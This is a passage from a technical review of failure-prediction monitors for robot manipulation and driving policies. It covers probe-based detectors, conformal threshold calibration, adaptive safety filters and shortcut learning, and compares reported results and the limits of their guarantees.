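| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 and 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 and 0 of 14 |

Podolinsky and colleagues write in their summary that the bounds on misses and false alarms stay valid in up to 86% of runs on unseen tasks, against at most 21% for other methods. They apply the 86% more narrowly in their list of contributions, only to false alarms and only to monitors that received a threshold. The detailed results support this narrower claim, but the 21% is still too low, because one conformal method met the 15% limit in 4 of 14 cases (29%). At a limit of 10%, Learn-then-Test produced no threshold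 for any monitor, while the two conformal methods met the limit in 7 and 5 cases.

The paper doesn't report how often both limits held together on unseen tasks. For limits of 20% and 35%, the separate counts imply that both held for between two and four of the seven monitors. Many monitors shared the same unseen tasks, so these fractions are rough.

Learn-then-Test's advantage over the conformal methods comes partly from raising fewer alarms. With a 20% limit on false alarms, it raised them in only 10.4% of successful runs on familiar tasks, compared with 19.2% for one conformal method, so its rate could rise further on unseen tasks before passing the limit. But it also detected only 37% of failures early on unseen tasks, compared with 62% for the conformal method.

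The guaranteed detection rates are also low. A monitor that meets the 35% limit may give no timely warning of 65% of failures. What an alarm means depends on how common failure is. If a share $p$ of runs fail, false alarms stay below $\alpha$ and early detection stays above $\beta$, then the share of alarms that are right is at least

$$\frac{p\beta}{p\beta+(1-p)\alpha}$$

With limits of 20% and 35%, this comes to about 71% on LIBERO-X, where 58% of the runs failed. If one run in 50 failed, the same limits would guarantee only about 3%.

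### Naming the failure and acting on it

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, from a list of ten that includes a failed grasp, a wrong object and no progress. An operator could use this to decide whether the robot should retry, stop or call someone. Podolinsky and colleagues tested these predictions at the first alarm, after merging rare types, and weighted the types equally. On new skills, the correct type was among the probe's top three guesses 56% of the time. The paper reports this as a 44% relative improvement over always guessing the three most common types from training, which scored 39%, but random guessing scored 43%.

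The top guess was right 20% of the time on new skills, against 14% for chance, and 22% of the time on unseen tasks with the real arm, against 20% for chance. So the prediction may help an operator narrow down the possibilities, but a robot shouldn't choose its recovery by the top guess alone.

In a few demonstrations, the team used predictions to trigger corrections. In one, the real arm was about to miss a toy mushroom. When the score crossed the threshold, the software paused the VLA model, a correction moved the wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the model resumed and grasped it. These were hand-picked examples with simple corrections, and the team didn't measure how often corrections help or how often they spoil a run that would have succeeded.

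### Searching for the moment that matters

VLA-TuG needs a person or another model to mark when each failure began. The method in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* needs only the outcome of each run and searches for the informative moments during training. It reads activations from the part of the VLA model that produces actions, and a recurrent network turns them into a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1.

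Training pairs a failed run with a successful one and compares their highest scores:

$$L=\max\Big(0,\ m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big)$$

The loss falls as the failed run's peak rises above the successful run's peak, until the gap reaches the margin $m$. With $m=1$, a peak of 0.8 in the failed run and 0.3 in the successful run gives a loss of 0.5. The formula doesn't specify where the peak should be, so the network can give low scores to ordinary movements in a failed run.

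After 50 rounds of training, the software adds another loss. It treats the largest jump in the failed run's score as the start of the failure, then pushes the average score after the jump above the average before it. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the failure starts at the fourth moment, and the averages are about 0.13 and 0.75. For OpenVLA, the jump came on average 42% of the way through a failed run, and a GPT-5.2 model that analyzed the videos put the start at 40%.

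On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 0.834 with OpenVLA and 0.892 with π0, compared with 0.775 and 0.801 for the summing version of SAFE. On unseen tasks with a real xArm 6, it reached 0.914 and 0.972 in two groups of tasks, but each test used only 40 runs of one held-out task. Its lead was much smaller on another simulated benchmark, where it scored 0.713 and a method that compares stored activations scored 0.704. Replacing the two losses with whole-run labels, with everything else unchanged, lowered balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 by about 19 points.

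Hide-and-Seek treats the moments before the jump as normal, while VLA-TuG's best scheme labels them dangerous. Both papers report gains over whole-run labels, but on different measures. Balanced accuracy counts an alarm as correct at any point in a failed run, even after the parcel is on the floor. On unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek's correct alarms came before the labelled start of failure by an average of 1.9% of the run with OpenVLA and 5.2% with π0, or about 0.6 and 1.6 seconds in a 30-second run. This might be enough to pause an arm, but 0.6 seconds would not be enough to stop the dock robot on wet concrete.

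The scores can also help choose actions. When the team sampled several actions from π0 and executed the one with the lowest failure score, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

### Predicting the result of a proposed action

The monitor in *ReAP* predicts the outcome of the robot's proposed action, because a situation can look fine even when the next action will cause a failure. It uses camera images rather than the VLA model's activations, so engineers can use it with a policy whose internals they can't access, as long as they can see the policy's proposed actions.

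A detector first learns to compress camera images into a short description and to score that description for risk. In training, the target score is 0 throughout successful runs and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of failed runs. This requires no labelled failure times but assumes that risk rises at the same pace in every failed run. The detector is then frozen, and a predictor learns to estimate the future description from the current one and the proposed actions. The detector scores this predicted description too, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted score exceeds its threshold.

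The paper's main measure gives more credit to earlier alarms. A failure caught a quarter of the way through a run earns 0.75, and a missed failure earns 0. The measure gives equal weight to the average of these credits and the share of successful runs that had no alarm. On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, ReAP scored 0.701 and the summing version of SAFE scored 0.622. With π0, the scores were 0.780 and 0.758.

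With OpenVLA, ReAP had a plain balanced accuracy of 0.770, compared with 0.808 for a monitor that combines unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions. But ReAP's alarms came earlier, on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 81% for the other monitor, counting misses as 100%. A robot that can still recover at the 33% point would benefit from this trade.

Adding the predictor to the detector improves performance modestly. With OpenVLA, the detector alone scored 0.671 on the main measure, the predictor alone 0.683 and the two together 0.701. Either part can trigger the combined system's alarm, so the combination can catch more failures but also includes the false alarms of both.

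Scores from the different papers aren't directly comparable. The summing version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.775 on unseen OpenVLA tasks in the Hide-and-Seek tests and 0.687 with the same VLA model in the ReAP tests, which used different test runs and thresholds.

### A failed task is not always dangerous

SAFE, VLA-TuG, Hide-and-Seek and ReAP all learn from labels that record whether the robot completed its task. In VLA-TuG's LIBERO-X data, the robot acted on the wrong object in 37% of the failures and got stuck or made no progress in another 14%. Most of these failures would not hurt anyone if they happened on a tabletop.

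The opposite error, labeling a dangerous moment as safe, is worse. Suppose an arm strikes a worker's hand and then puts the parcel in the right place. The run counts as a success, so whole-run labels mark every moment as safe, including the blow, and training lowers the threat score for similar movements. If the monitor raised an alarm anyway, the evaluation would count it as false. Training on the successful runs that broke safety rules in the tests by Fan and colleagues would have the same effect.

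VLA-TuG already uses one recurrent network to feed separate outputs for the failure score and the failure type. Engineers could add a similar output for physical danger and train it on labels for harm, such as excessive contact force, a broken object or a person too close to the arm. They would still have to test whether the activations contain enough information to predict danger, because a VLA model that learned only to imitate successful demonstrations may encode very little about a worker's hand, even if it represents the parcel in great detail.

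## Setting the alarm threshold

Even a monitor trained on labels for physical harm needs an alarm threshold, and a good threshold depends on how rare harm is. Suppose one warehouse run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the dangerous runs and 5% of the safe ones. In 100,000 runs, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also raises an alarm in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, just under 2%, are correct.

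The base rate is the share of runs that are dangerous. At this base rate, the monitor could flag only about one in 1,050 safe runs if half its alarms are to be correct.

Repeated checks within a run add false alarms. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the robot checks ten times a second for a minute, the chance of at least one is $1-0.999^{600}$, or 45%, assuming the checks are independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure is probably lower, but how much lower can't be calculated from the rate per check alone.

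The usual solution is to treat each run as one case and keep only its highest score. A fixed threshold triggers an alarm during the run exactly when that score exceeds it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* states its guarantee in this form, so the guarantee covers a false alarm at any point in a new successful run, up to a maximum length.

### Calibrating on 99 successful runs

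Suppose an engineer wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. She finishes training the monitor, collects 99 new successful runs, records the highest score in each and sorts these 99 numbers from smallest to largest. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the rule for which one to use. With $N$ runs and a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, it is number

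$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes the next successful run from the 99 already on the list, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5% (or less if scores can tie). The 5% limit holds for any scoring method, even a bad one, though a bad one will miss most failures.

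The guarantee covers a new successful run of the same policy under the same conditions. It doesn't limit the false-alarm rate on wet mornings alone, and it doesn't cover runs that end in harm. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected. Any one set may be unusually calm, which makes the threshold too low. If the runs are independent and the scores don't tie, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 8% for about one set in ten. A stricter version of the method, which Binny and Dixit use in work described below, allows for this variation.

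With fewer than 19 runs, the score specified by the rule is beyond the end of the list, and the only threshold with a 5% guarantee is one that never raises an alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly 19 runs per task, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. Leaving out the "+1" can raise the false-alarm rate. With 20 runs, the rule would then select the 19th score instead of the 20th, and the expected rate would be 2 in 21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a quantile without the "+1" and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

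The same ranking can set a threshold that changes during a run, like FAIL-Detect's. *Foresight* (2026) sets it to $\delta_t=\mu_t+\hat q\,\sigma_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$, $\sigma_t$ is their typical deviation and $\hat q$ comes from ranking each run's largest deviation. *Foresight* uses the same runs to estimate the average and to rank the deviations, which makes those runs look slightly more typical than a new one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* avoids this by estimating the average on one group of calibration runs and ranking the deviations on another.

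### When exchangeability breaks

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old runs and the new one is equally likely. Independent runs under unchanging conditions satisfy this, but successive frames within a run don't, which is another reason to calibrate on whole runs.

The assumption can fail when the task or surroundings change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour among the causes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) adds traffic density, visibility and social norms. The change in dock lighting described earlier, which raised every threat score, would also void the 5% guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each task, which requires recorded runs of that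 task.

The robot's response can also change the conditions it was calibrated for. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, consider a robot that predicts where others will move and uses the calibrated prediction error as its safety distance. The calibration data were collected without that safety distance. When the robot starts to keep it, the others move differently and the old errors no longer apply. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the resulting loop, in which updating the policy with new calibration data changes the data again.

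If an alarm has no effect until it goes off, the robot behaves as it did during calibration up to that moment, which largely avoids this problem within a run. But the bound doesn't cover what happens after the robot resumes, nor does it cover a dock where forklift drivers have learned to cut in front of a robot that always brakes.

Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly, each time with data from the current controller. They prove that the process converges if each change in the safety distance causes a smaller change in the next one. In simulations with two and three agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how far a new policy may depart from one known to be safe, because the size of the shift is hard to measure directly.

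Repeated tuning is easier to overlook. Suppose the engineer tries 20 versions of the score on the same 99 runs and keeps the one with the lowest threshold. That threshold may be low because of peculiarities in those runs, and new runs will probably exceed it more than 5% of the time. She should set the final threshold on runs she didn't use to choose the score.

### Bounding missed threats

To limit missed threats, engineers have to calibrate on dangerous runs. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply the same ranking argument to these runs. If an engineer has 19 dangerous runs and raises an alarm at or above the lowest score among them, a new dangerous run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all of them, which limits misses to 5%. With fewer than 19 runs, the only way to guarantee that limit is to raise an alarm every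 time. Luo and colleagues suggest using about 30 dangerous runs in practice.

A threshold that meets the limit on false alarms may not meet the limit on misses. Suppose keeping false alarms to 5% requires a threshold of at least 0.62, and keeping misses to 5% requires one of at most 0.41. No threshold meets both limits, because the scores of safe and dangerous runs overlap too much, and more calibration data won't reduce the overlap. The same problem can make VLA-TuG's joint guarantee impossible to meet, which is why its software sometimes returns no threshold.

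A bound on misses also doesn't guarantee any lead time. Feldman and colleagues had a person watch a robot's runs and stop each one when it became unsafe. Their warning system flags states that resemble these stopping points, with a bound on the share of future unsafe states it misses. If the person stops a run only when a quadcopter is about to hit something, the alarm may come just as late. They therefore suggest stopping runs early or labelling a state from several steps before the failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) instead bounds the chance that a robot accepts a proposed action that would cause a spill.

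Luo and colleagues tested their warnings on recorded driving data and reported false-alarm rates below 1% in many settings. They note that the bound applies to each dangerous situation separately, so misses can still cluster. This may not matter to a driver who will face at most one collision, but a company with 500 robots could see dozens of misses on the same icy morning.

### Adjusting after errors

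When conditions keep changing, the robot can adjust its calibration as it works. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that predicts a set of possible outcomes and checks whether the actual outcome falls inside. It then updates the error level $\alpha_t$ used for the next set:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

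Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.2 and a step of 0.05, each error lowers the level by 0.04 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.01. After two errors in a row, the level falls from 0.20 to 0.12, so the set widens from the 80th percentile of past errors to the 88th.

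The long-run error rate approaches the target however the data change. With these settings, the average error rate over $T$ steps is within $17/T$ of the 0.2 target. This bound rules out no error rate for the first 21 steps, but after 1,700 steps it keeps the average within one percentage point of the target. The errors can still come at the worst moments. A robot that repeatedly used four infinitely wide sets and then one empty set would meet the target without predicting anything. Gibbs and Candès warn that a large step size makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that adaptive methods generally don't give probabilistic guarantees for control.

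The method also needs quick feedback on whether its predictions were wrong. The robot can check a forecast of the next camera image within a fraction of a second. If an alarm stops the robot, the method may never get feedback on that alarm, because nobody knows whether the robot would have slid. If the method misses a threat, the only feedback is the collision.

### A safety filter that checks its world model

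The method in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) adapts to errors in the world model's predictions instead of waiting for a collision. It extends the latent safety filter developed by Nakamura and colleagues. At each step, the world model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$, and the encoder then infers the state $z_t$ using the new camera image. The prediction error is the distance between the two.

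Adaptive conformal inference turns past errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$. The prediction set contains every latent state within that radius of the next prediction, up to a maximum radius $q_{\max}$, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in the set:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{z}\,V(z)\quad\text{where}\quad \lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le\min(q_{t+1},q_{\max})$$

If this pessimistic value falls to a chosen limit, a safety policy takes over. When the world model predicts well, the set is small and the filter rarely interferes. The maximum radius keeps the search away from latent states that may not correspond to any physical state. The filter starts at this maximum, so it is most cautious before it has observed any errors.

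Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs, then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. The prediction error rose as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle. With UNISafe, the car collided. UNISafe's ensemble was confidently wrong, as its score hardly changed in the zone and stayed below the threshold until the collision. ACoFi, another adaptive filter, gave no useful warning because it compares the safety value with the target used to train it, and both came from the same faulty world model.

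In the next simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the world model made only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. When Cao and Bansal then delayed the camera images or changed the world model's time step, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures. UNISafe often stalled because it treated so many situations as unfamiliar. The new filter also left more runs unfinished than it had before these changes.

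They also made 480 runs on a physical Franka arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed commands that had previously succeeded or failed and counted how many failures each filter prevented. All the filters prevented many failures under normal conditions. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still did well. When the images arrived ten frames late, the best of the other filters prevented 50% fewer failures than the new one. Because the commands were fixed, UNISafe couldn't stall as it had in the simulation.

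The paper's theorem is weaker than these results might suggest. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the settings used on the physical arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of steps. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that this may not hold once the filter starts making recovery movements.

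They also describe their method as reactive. The simulated car had time to steer between entering the slippery zone and reaching the obstacle, but if the dock robot's world model predicts dry concrete, the first large error may not come until the robot is sliding.

### SAGE and the familiar aisle

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, also move the threshold in response to prediction errors. Their system, SAGE, uses an ensemble world model to calculate a threat score that they call fear:

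$$F_t=\beta\,\hat c_t+(1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma_t$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, $\hat\sigma_t$ is the model's uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. SAGE also calculates fear over several predicted steps to detect dangers that take time to develop.

A second signal, called curiosity, is the distance between the state the model predicted and the state that followed, $C_t=\lVert\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert$. It sets the alarm threshold:

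$$\tau_t=\tau_{\max}-\rho(C_t)(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

The function $\rho$ rescales curiosity using a running average of recent values. If $F_t>\tau_t$, an expert takes over and keeps control for a short time, so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. SAGE then trains its own policy to imitate the expert, giving more weight to moments when the expert's action seems much better than its own.

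The uncertainty term fails to capture how much the networks disagree, because Hu and colleagues calculate it by averaging the spread that each network predicts. Five networks that each predict a different outcome with little spread would still produce a low $\hat\sigma_t$.

In the first experiment, a simulated car drove one route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to another for 500. Fear and takeovers rose after the switch and later declined. SAGE's performance dropped less than that of two other learning methods and recovered faster. However, its expert on the second route was a policy already trained there, which the other methods didn't have.

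The next experiment used recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company, and altered versions in which other vehicles behaved more dangerously. These are the results on 100 test scenarios, averaged over five repetitions:

| Method | Success, normal traffic | Collisions, normal traffic | Success, dangerous traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (standard reinforcement learning) | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
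| FNI-RL (an earlier fear-based method) | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

SAGE drove only about 5% slower than SAC in dangerous traffic, so it didn't achieve this by driving very slowly. In another simulation, a pedestrian stepped out from in front of a parked truck. Standard reinforcement learning still led to collisions after long training, while SAGE gradually learned to keep a longer time to collision.

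On a physical wheeled robot, SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, 20 in each of four obstacle courses. HG-DAgger, which also learns from expert interventions, succeeded in 70, and a conventional planner in 58. The training simulator reproduced the map, the obstacles and the moving obstacle's pattern of motion, so these trials tested how well the robot handled hazards it had practised.

None of these experiments tests a rare hazard in a well-known place, where SAGE's threshold is highest. Suppose $\beta=0.7$ and the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.7. (The paper doesn't give its own values.) A worker is about to step out, and the model predicts a 60% chance of collision:

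| | New aisle | Familiar aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of collision | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Fear | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Rescaled curiosity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Threshold | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Takeover? | Yes | No |

Familiarity both lowers the fear score and raises the threshold, even though the worker is in just as much danger in either aisle. A thousand uneventful trips might also lead the model to predict a collision chance well below 60%.

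When the worker appeared, the prediction error would rise and lower the threshold, but only after the model had failed to predict the worker. In the pedestrian simulation, the car chose an action every half second, so a delay of one decision would matter. A film of oil might not increase the error until the wheels slipped.

It is reasonable to tolerate more uncertainty from a well-trained model, because it deserves more trust and calling an expert over every slight doubt on a familiar route would be wasteful. These reasons don't justify tolerating a higher chance of collision. An engineer could let curiosity adjust the limit on $\hat\sigma_t$ and keep a separate, fixed limit on $\hat c_t$. Hu and colleagues don't compare SAGE with a fixed-threshold version, so their results don't show whether adjusting the threshold helps.

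### What each response costs

Whether an alarm that is right 2% of the time is useful depends on what the robot does next. Suppose a response costs $c$ seconds whether or not it was needed, and prevents a fraction $r$ of harms that would each cost $L$ seconds. It is better than carrying on if the probability of harm exceeds

$$p=\frac{c}{rL}$$

Suppose a collision with a pallet means an hour of lost work. Slowing down takes 10 seconds and prevents 80% of collisions, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a collision is above 0.35%. Stopping until someone checks the floor takes five minutes and prevents 95%. Stopping is better than continuing at normal speed when the probability is above 8.8%, but it is better than slowing down only when the probability is above 54%. At 2%, the robot should therefore slow down. This calculation requires a calibrated probability, not a raw threat score,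 and it suits pallets better than people, for whom the fixed distance and force limits still apply.

Some responses have a negative $r$, so no threshold makes them worthwhile. Hard braking on wet concrete can start a slide. A car that stops suddenly can be hit from behind, which is one reason developers have sometimes suppressed braking alarms. A robot arm that freezes while pouring will keep pouring. A quadcopter can't just switch off its motors, so Feldman and colleagues' backup controller instead steers it towards states recorded in earlier safe flights.

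In the four Waymo cases that Hu and colleagues illustrate, the expert avoided collisions by moving sideways, sometimes while braking. When an obstacle cut across the physical robot's path, the expert usually stopped abruptly, but after further training the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a toppled vase because the robot can try again. That is true of a robot arm at a shelf, but a robot that stalls in a forklift lane may cause a collision.

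## How predictions fail when conditions change

Weighing a response against its cost works only while a threat score keeps the meaning it had when the engineer calibrated it. Suppose the dock robot has spent a year learning that a yellow sign usually comes before a wet floor, and it now slows down at every one. Five kinds of change can make its predictions wrong:

| Change | Example at the dock | Usual error |
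|---|---|---|
| The cue looks different | The cleaners switch to orange cones | Missed threat |
| The cue no longer means danger | The sign stays out all day, mostly on dry concrete | False alarm |
| Danger arrives without the cue | A pallet truck leaks oil and nobody puts out a sign | Missed threat |
| The robot's body or surroundings behave differently | The tyres wear smooth | Alarm too late, so a missed threat |
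| A new policy takes the robot to new states | An update makes it cross the dock faster and by another route | Either error |

These are only tendencies. New tyres would cause needless stops, and an anomaly detector would probably raise an alarm at an orange cone because its training data contained none. People can also alter a robot's inputs on purpose, and a predictor's good results under accidental changes are weak evidence of how it would perform under deliberate ones.

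Worn tyres or a faster policy can make an alarm come too late even if the predictor recognises the water perfectly. On the wet floor described earlier, the robot needs 0.76 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so an alarm one metre before the pallet is early enough. If wear lowers the friction coefficient from 0.15 to 0.10, the robot needs 1.15 metres. At 2.5 metres per second on unworn tyres, it needs 2.1 metres. The same alarm is too late in both cases.

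Some changes don't show up in the camera image. Suppose the robot used to pass the sign 50 times a month, and the floor was wet on 45 of those occasions. Then a new supervisor tells the cleaners to leave the sign out, and the robot passes it 450 times a month, still with 45 wet floors. The chance that the floor is wet when the sign is out has fallen from 90% to 10%, but each image of the sign looks like those in the training data, so an anomaly detector won't flag it. Detecting the change requires a record of what happened after each sign.

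### Too broad, too narrow or based on a shortcut

A predictor has to generalise, because no two images of a wet floor are identical. If it generalises too narrowly, it recognises the yellow sign it was trained on but misses an orange cone, and if it generalises too broadly, it brakes for anything yellow. A predictor that relies on colour rather than shape can make both mistakes, braking for a forklift driver's yellow vest and missing the cone. Moving the alarm threshold wouldn't correct both, because the vest would still score higher than the cone.

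People face a similar problem. Baczkowski, Haaker and Schwabe write in *Inferring danger with minimal aversive experience* that conditioning mostly helps people detect threats they already know or ones that resemble them. Memories of a harmful event also include incidental details, which can later serve as extra warnings. But people can also infer danger from things they learned when they were safe. Someone who has often seen a neighbour buying dog food may expect a dog nearby when they next meet the neighbour. A person at the dock could see a mop and bucket and expect a wet floor, but a network that has learned only about yellow signs can't make that inference.

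Shortcut learning is a model's tendency to rely on a correlation that happens to hold in its training data. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied it extensively in computer vision but only recently in robotics. The dock robot could easily learn to recognise the loading dock instead of the water, and its test results might still look excellent.

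Suppose a robot makes 1,000 trips, 100 of them to the dock, and slides on a wet floor on 20 of the dock trips and nowhere else. A predictor could score every dock trip 1 and every other trip 0, regardless of the floor's condition. It would rank the slide higher in all 18,000 pairs of a slide and a safe trip elsewhere and tie in the 1,600 pairs of a slide and a safe dock trip, giving it an AUROC of 0.96. On the dock trips alone, where the robot needs the warning, its AUROC would be 0.5. If the cleaners then started mopping a different aisle instead, the predictor would miss the wet floor there and keep slowing the robot at a dry dock.

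The same pattern appears in real data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which studies AI agents, not robots, tested a scorer that was given each task's difficulty but no data from the run. Its AUROC was 0.9454 across all tasks combined and 0.5000 within each task.

Monitors also commonly use elapsed time as a shortcut, so the SAFE team compared runs at equal length. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a simple monitor reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on 500 simulated runs because successful runs ended early. *RESCUE* (2026) tested a monitor that counts the steps since the robot last made progress. Its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the comparison controlled for elapsed time.

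### The OpenVLA early-warning study

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA on five simulated tabletop tasks, altering only the camera image and leaving the objects and instructions unchanged. In 100 runs per condition, OpenVLA succeeded 57 times with the ordinary image and 17 times with a black rectangle covering part of it.

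Researchers recorded OpenVLA's activations at each step and trained a linear probe to recognise the moments before a failure. Software marked a failure when the arm took the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If none of these happened in a failed run, it marked the moment time ran out. In failed runs with a black rectangle, the probe separated the 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that jittered the image slightly and measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

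Mahato and Ren then tried the same probe, without retraining it, on images that they had shifted sideways or up and down. Its AUROC in the failed runs fell to 0.689. They also tried altered colours, but all 100 of those runs succeeded, so there were no failures to predict. (This is odd, since 43 runs failed with the ordinary image.)

The probe would probably score much lower than 0.972 on a new task. The training and test runs were separate, but they used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. A test run could therefore nearly repeat a training run, and the probe might only be recognising the point where the earlier run failed with the same arrangement of objects. At the dock, this would be like testing a predictor on the same puddle beside the same pallet it was trained on. Mahato and Ren claim only that the activations separate the moments before failure in hindsight, not that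 they predicted failures in independent runs.

The shifted images also reused the tasks and starting positions, so a new arrangement might lower the AUROC further. Still, a score above chance makes it less likely that the probe relied on something specific to the black rectangle. It could have responded to poor image quality in general or to how far the task had progressed.

The probe also gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run when nobody had altered the image. One reason is that Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores at individual steps. In a run of 300 steps, about 15 would exceed such a threshold. Calibrating on the highest score in each run, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

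The count of 3.32 is uncertain. Mahato and Ren set the threshold and counted the warnings on the same runs, so the rate in new runs could differ. Some of the warnings may also have been correct, because OpenVLA often failed even with the ordinary image. During each warning, the software replaced the robot's action with a dummy command, which could have changed the rest of the run.

### SAFECAST and altered copies of a task

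Engineers can change the scene themselves during training. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this with SAFE's probe. They took a task that the robot's policy had already attempted, altered something that shouldn't matter, ran the policy again and recorded whether it succeeded. In simulation, they either put an extra object on the table or reworded the instruction. On a real Franka arm, they also changed the background, added clutter and combined visual changes with new wording.

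Each altered run has a counterpart with the same goal. If the arm succeeds with and without an extra mug on the table, the two runs are evidence that the mug alone doesn't predict failure. If the arm reaches for the mug and fails, the run provides an example of the activations that accompany this mistake. The team added the altered runs to the original training runs and labeled each run with its own outcome, so training doesn't compare the two runs directly. The team also added altered runs to the data used for setting the threshold.

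For the dock robot, an engineer could record the same wet patch with a yellow sign, an orange cone and no marker, then record all three again on dry concrete. A predictor that used only the marker would give the same answer for each marker whether the concrete was wet or dry, so it would get three of the six cases wrong.

These are the results on tasks with larger changes, averaged over a range of thresholds:

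| Test | F-measure if every run counts as a failure | F-measure, SAFE | F-measure, SAFECAST | Area under curve, SAFE | Area under curve, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.327 | 0.447 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.594 | 0.801 |
| π0, real arm | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.263 | 0.381 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.550 | 0.666 |

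The areas under these curves aren't comparable with the AUROC figures given elsewhere. Rajaprakash and colleagues drew each curve by varying the conformal error level, which covers only part of the usual range, so an area below 0.5 doesn't mean the probe did worse than guessing.

SAFECAST improved both measures in all four tests. The increase in area was statistically significant in three of them, but the largest increase, for OpenVLA, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the real arm with π0, even the improved probe had a lower F-measure than a rule that always predicts failure, which is useless in practice but scores well when most runs fail.

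More variety didn't reliably improve results. The team also tried different lighting, coloured tabletops, passive-voice instructions and instructions with extra negatives, but pooling these changes generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and simple paraphrases. Combining visual and language changes gave the best F-measure for both models in simulation, but for π0 it also gave the smallest area under the curve (0.282, compared with 0.469 for visual changes alone).

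*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that more training data reduces shortcuts in robot policies only if it introduces the relevant variation. A thousand photographs of the yellow sign in different light would help the dock robot recognise the sign, but wouldn't teach it that the sign and the water can occur separately.

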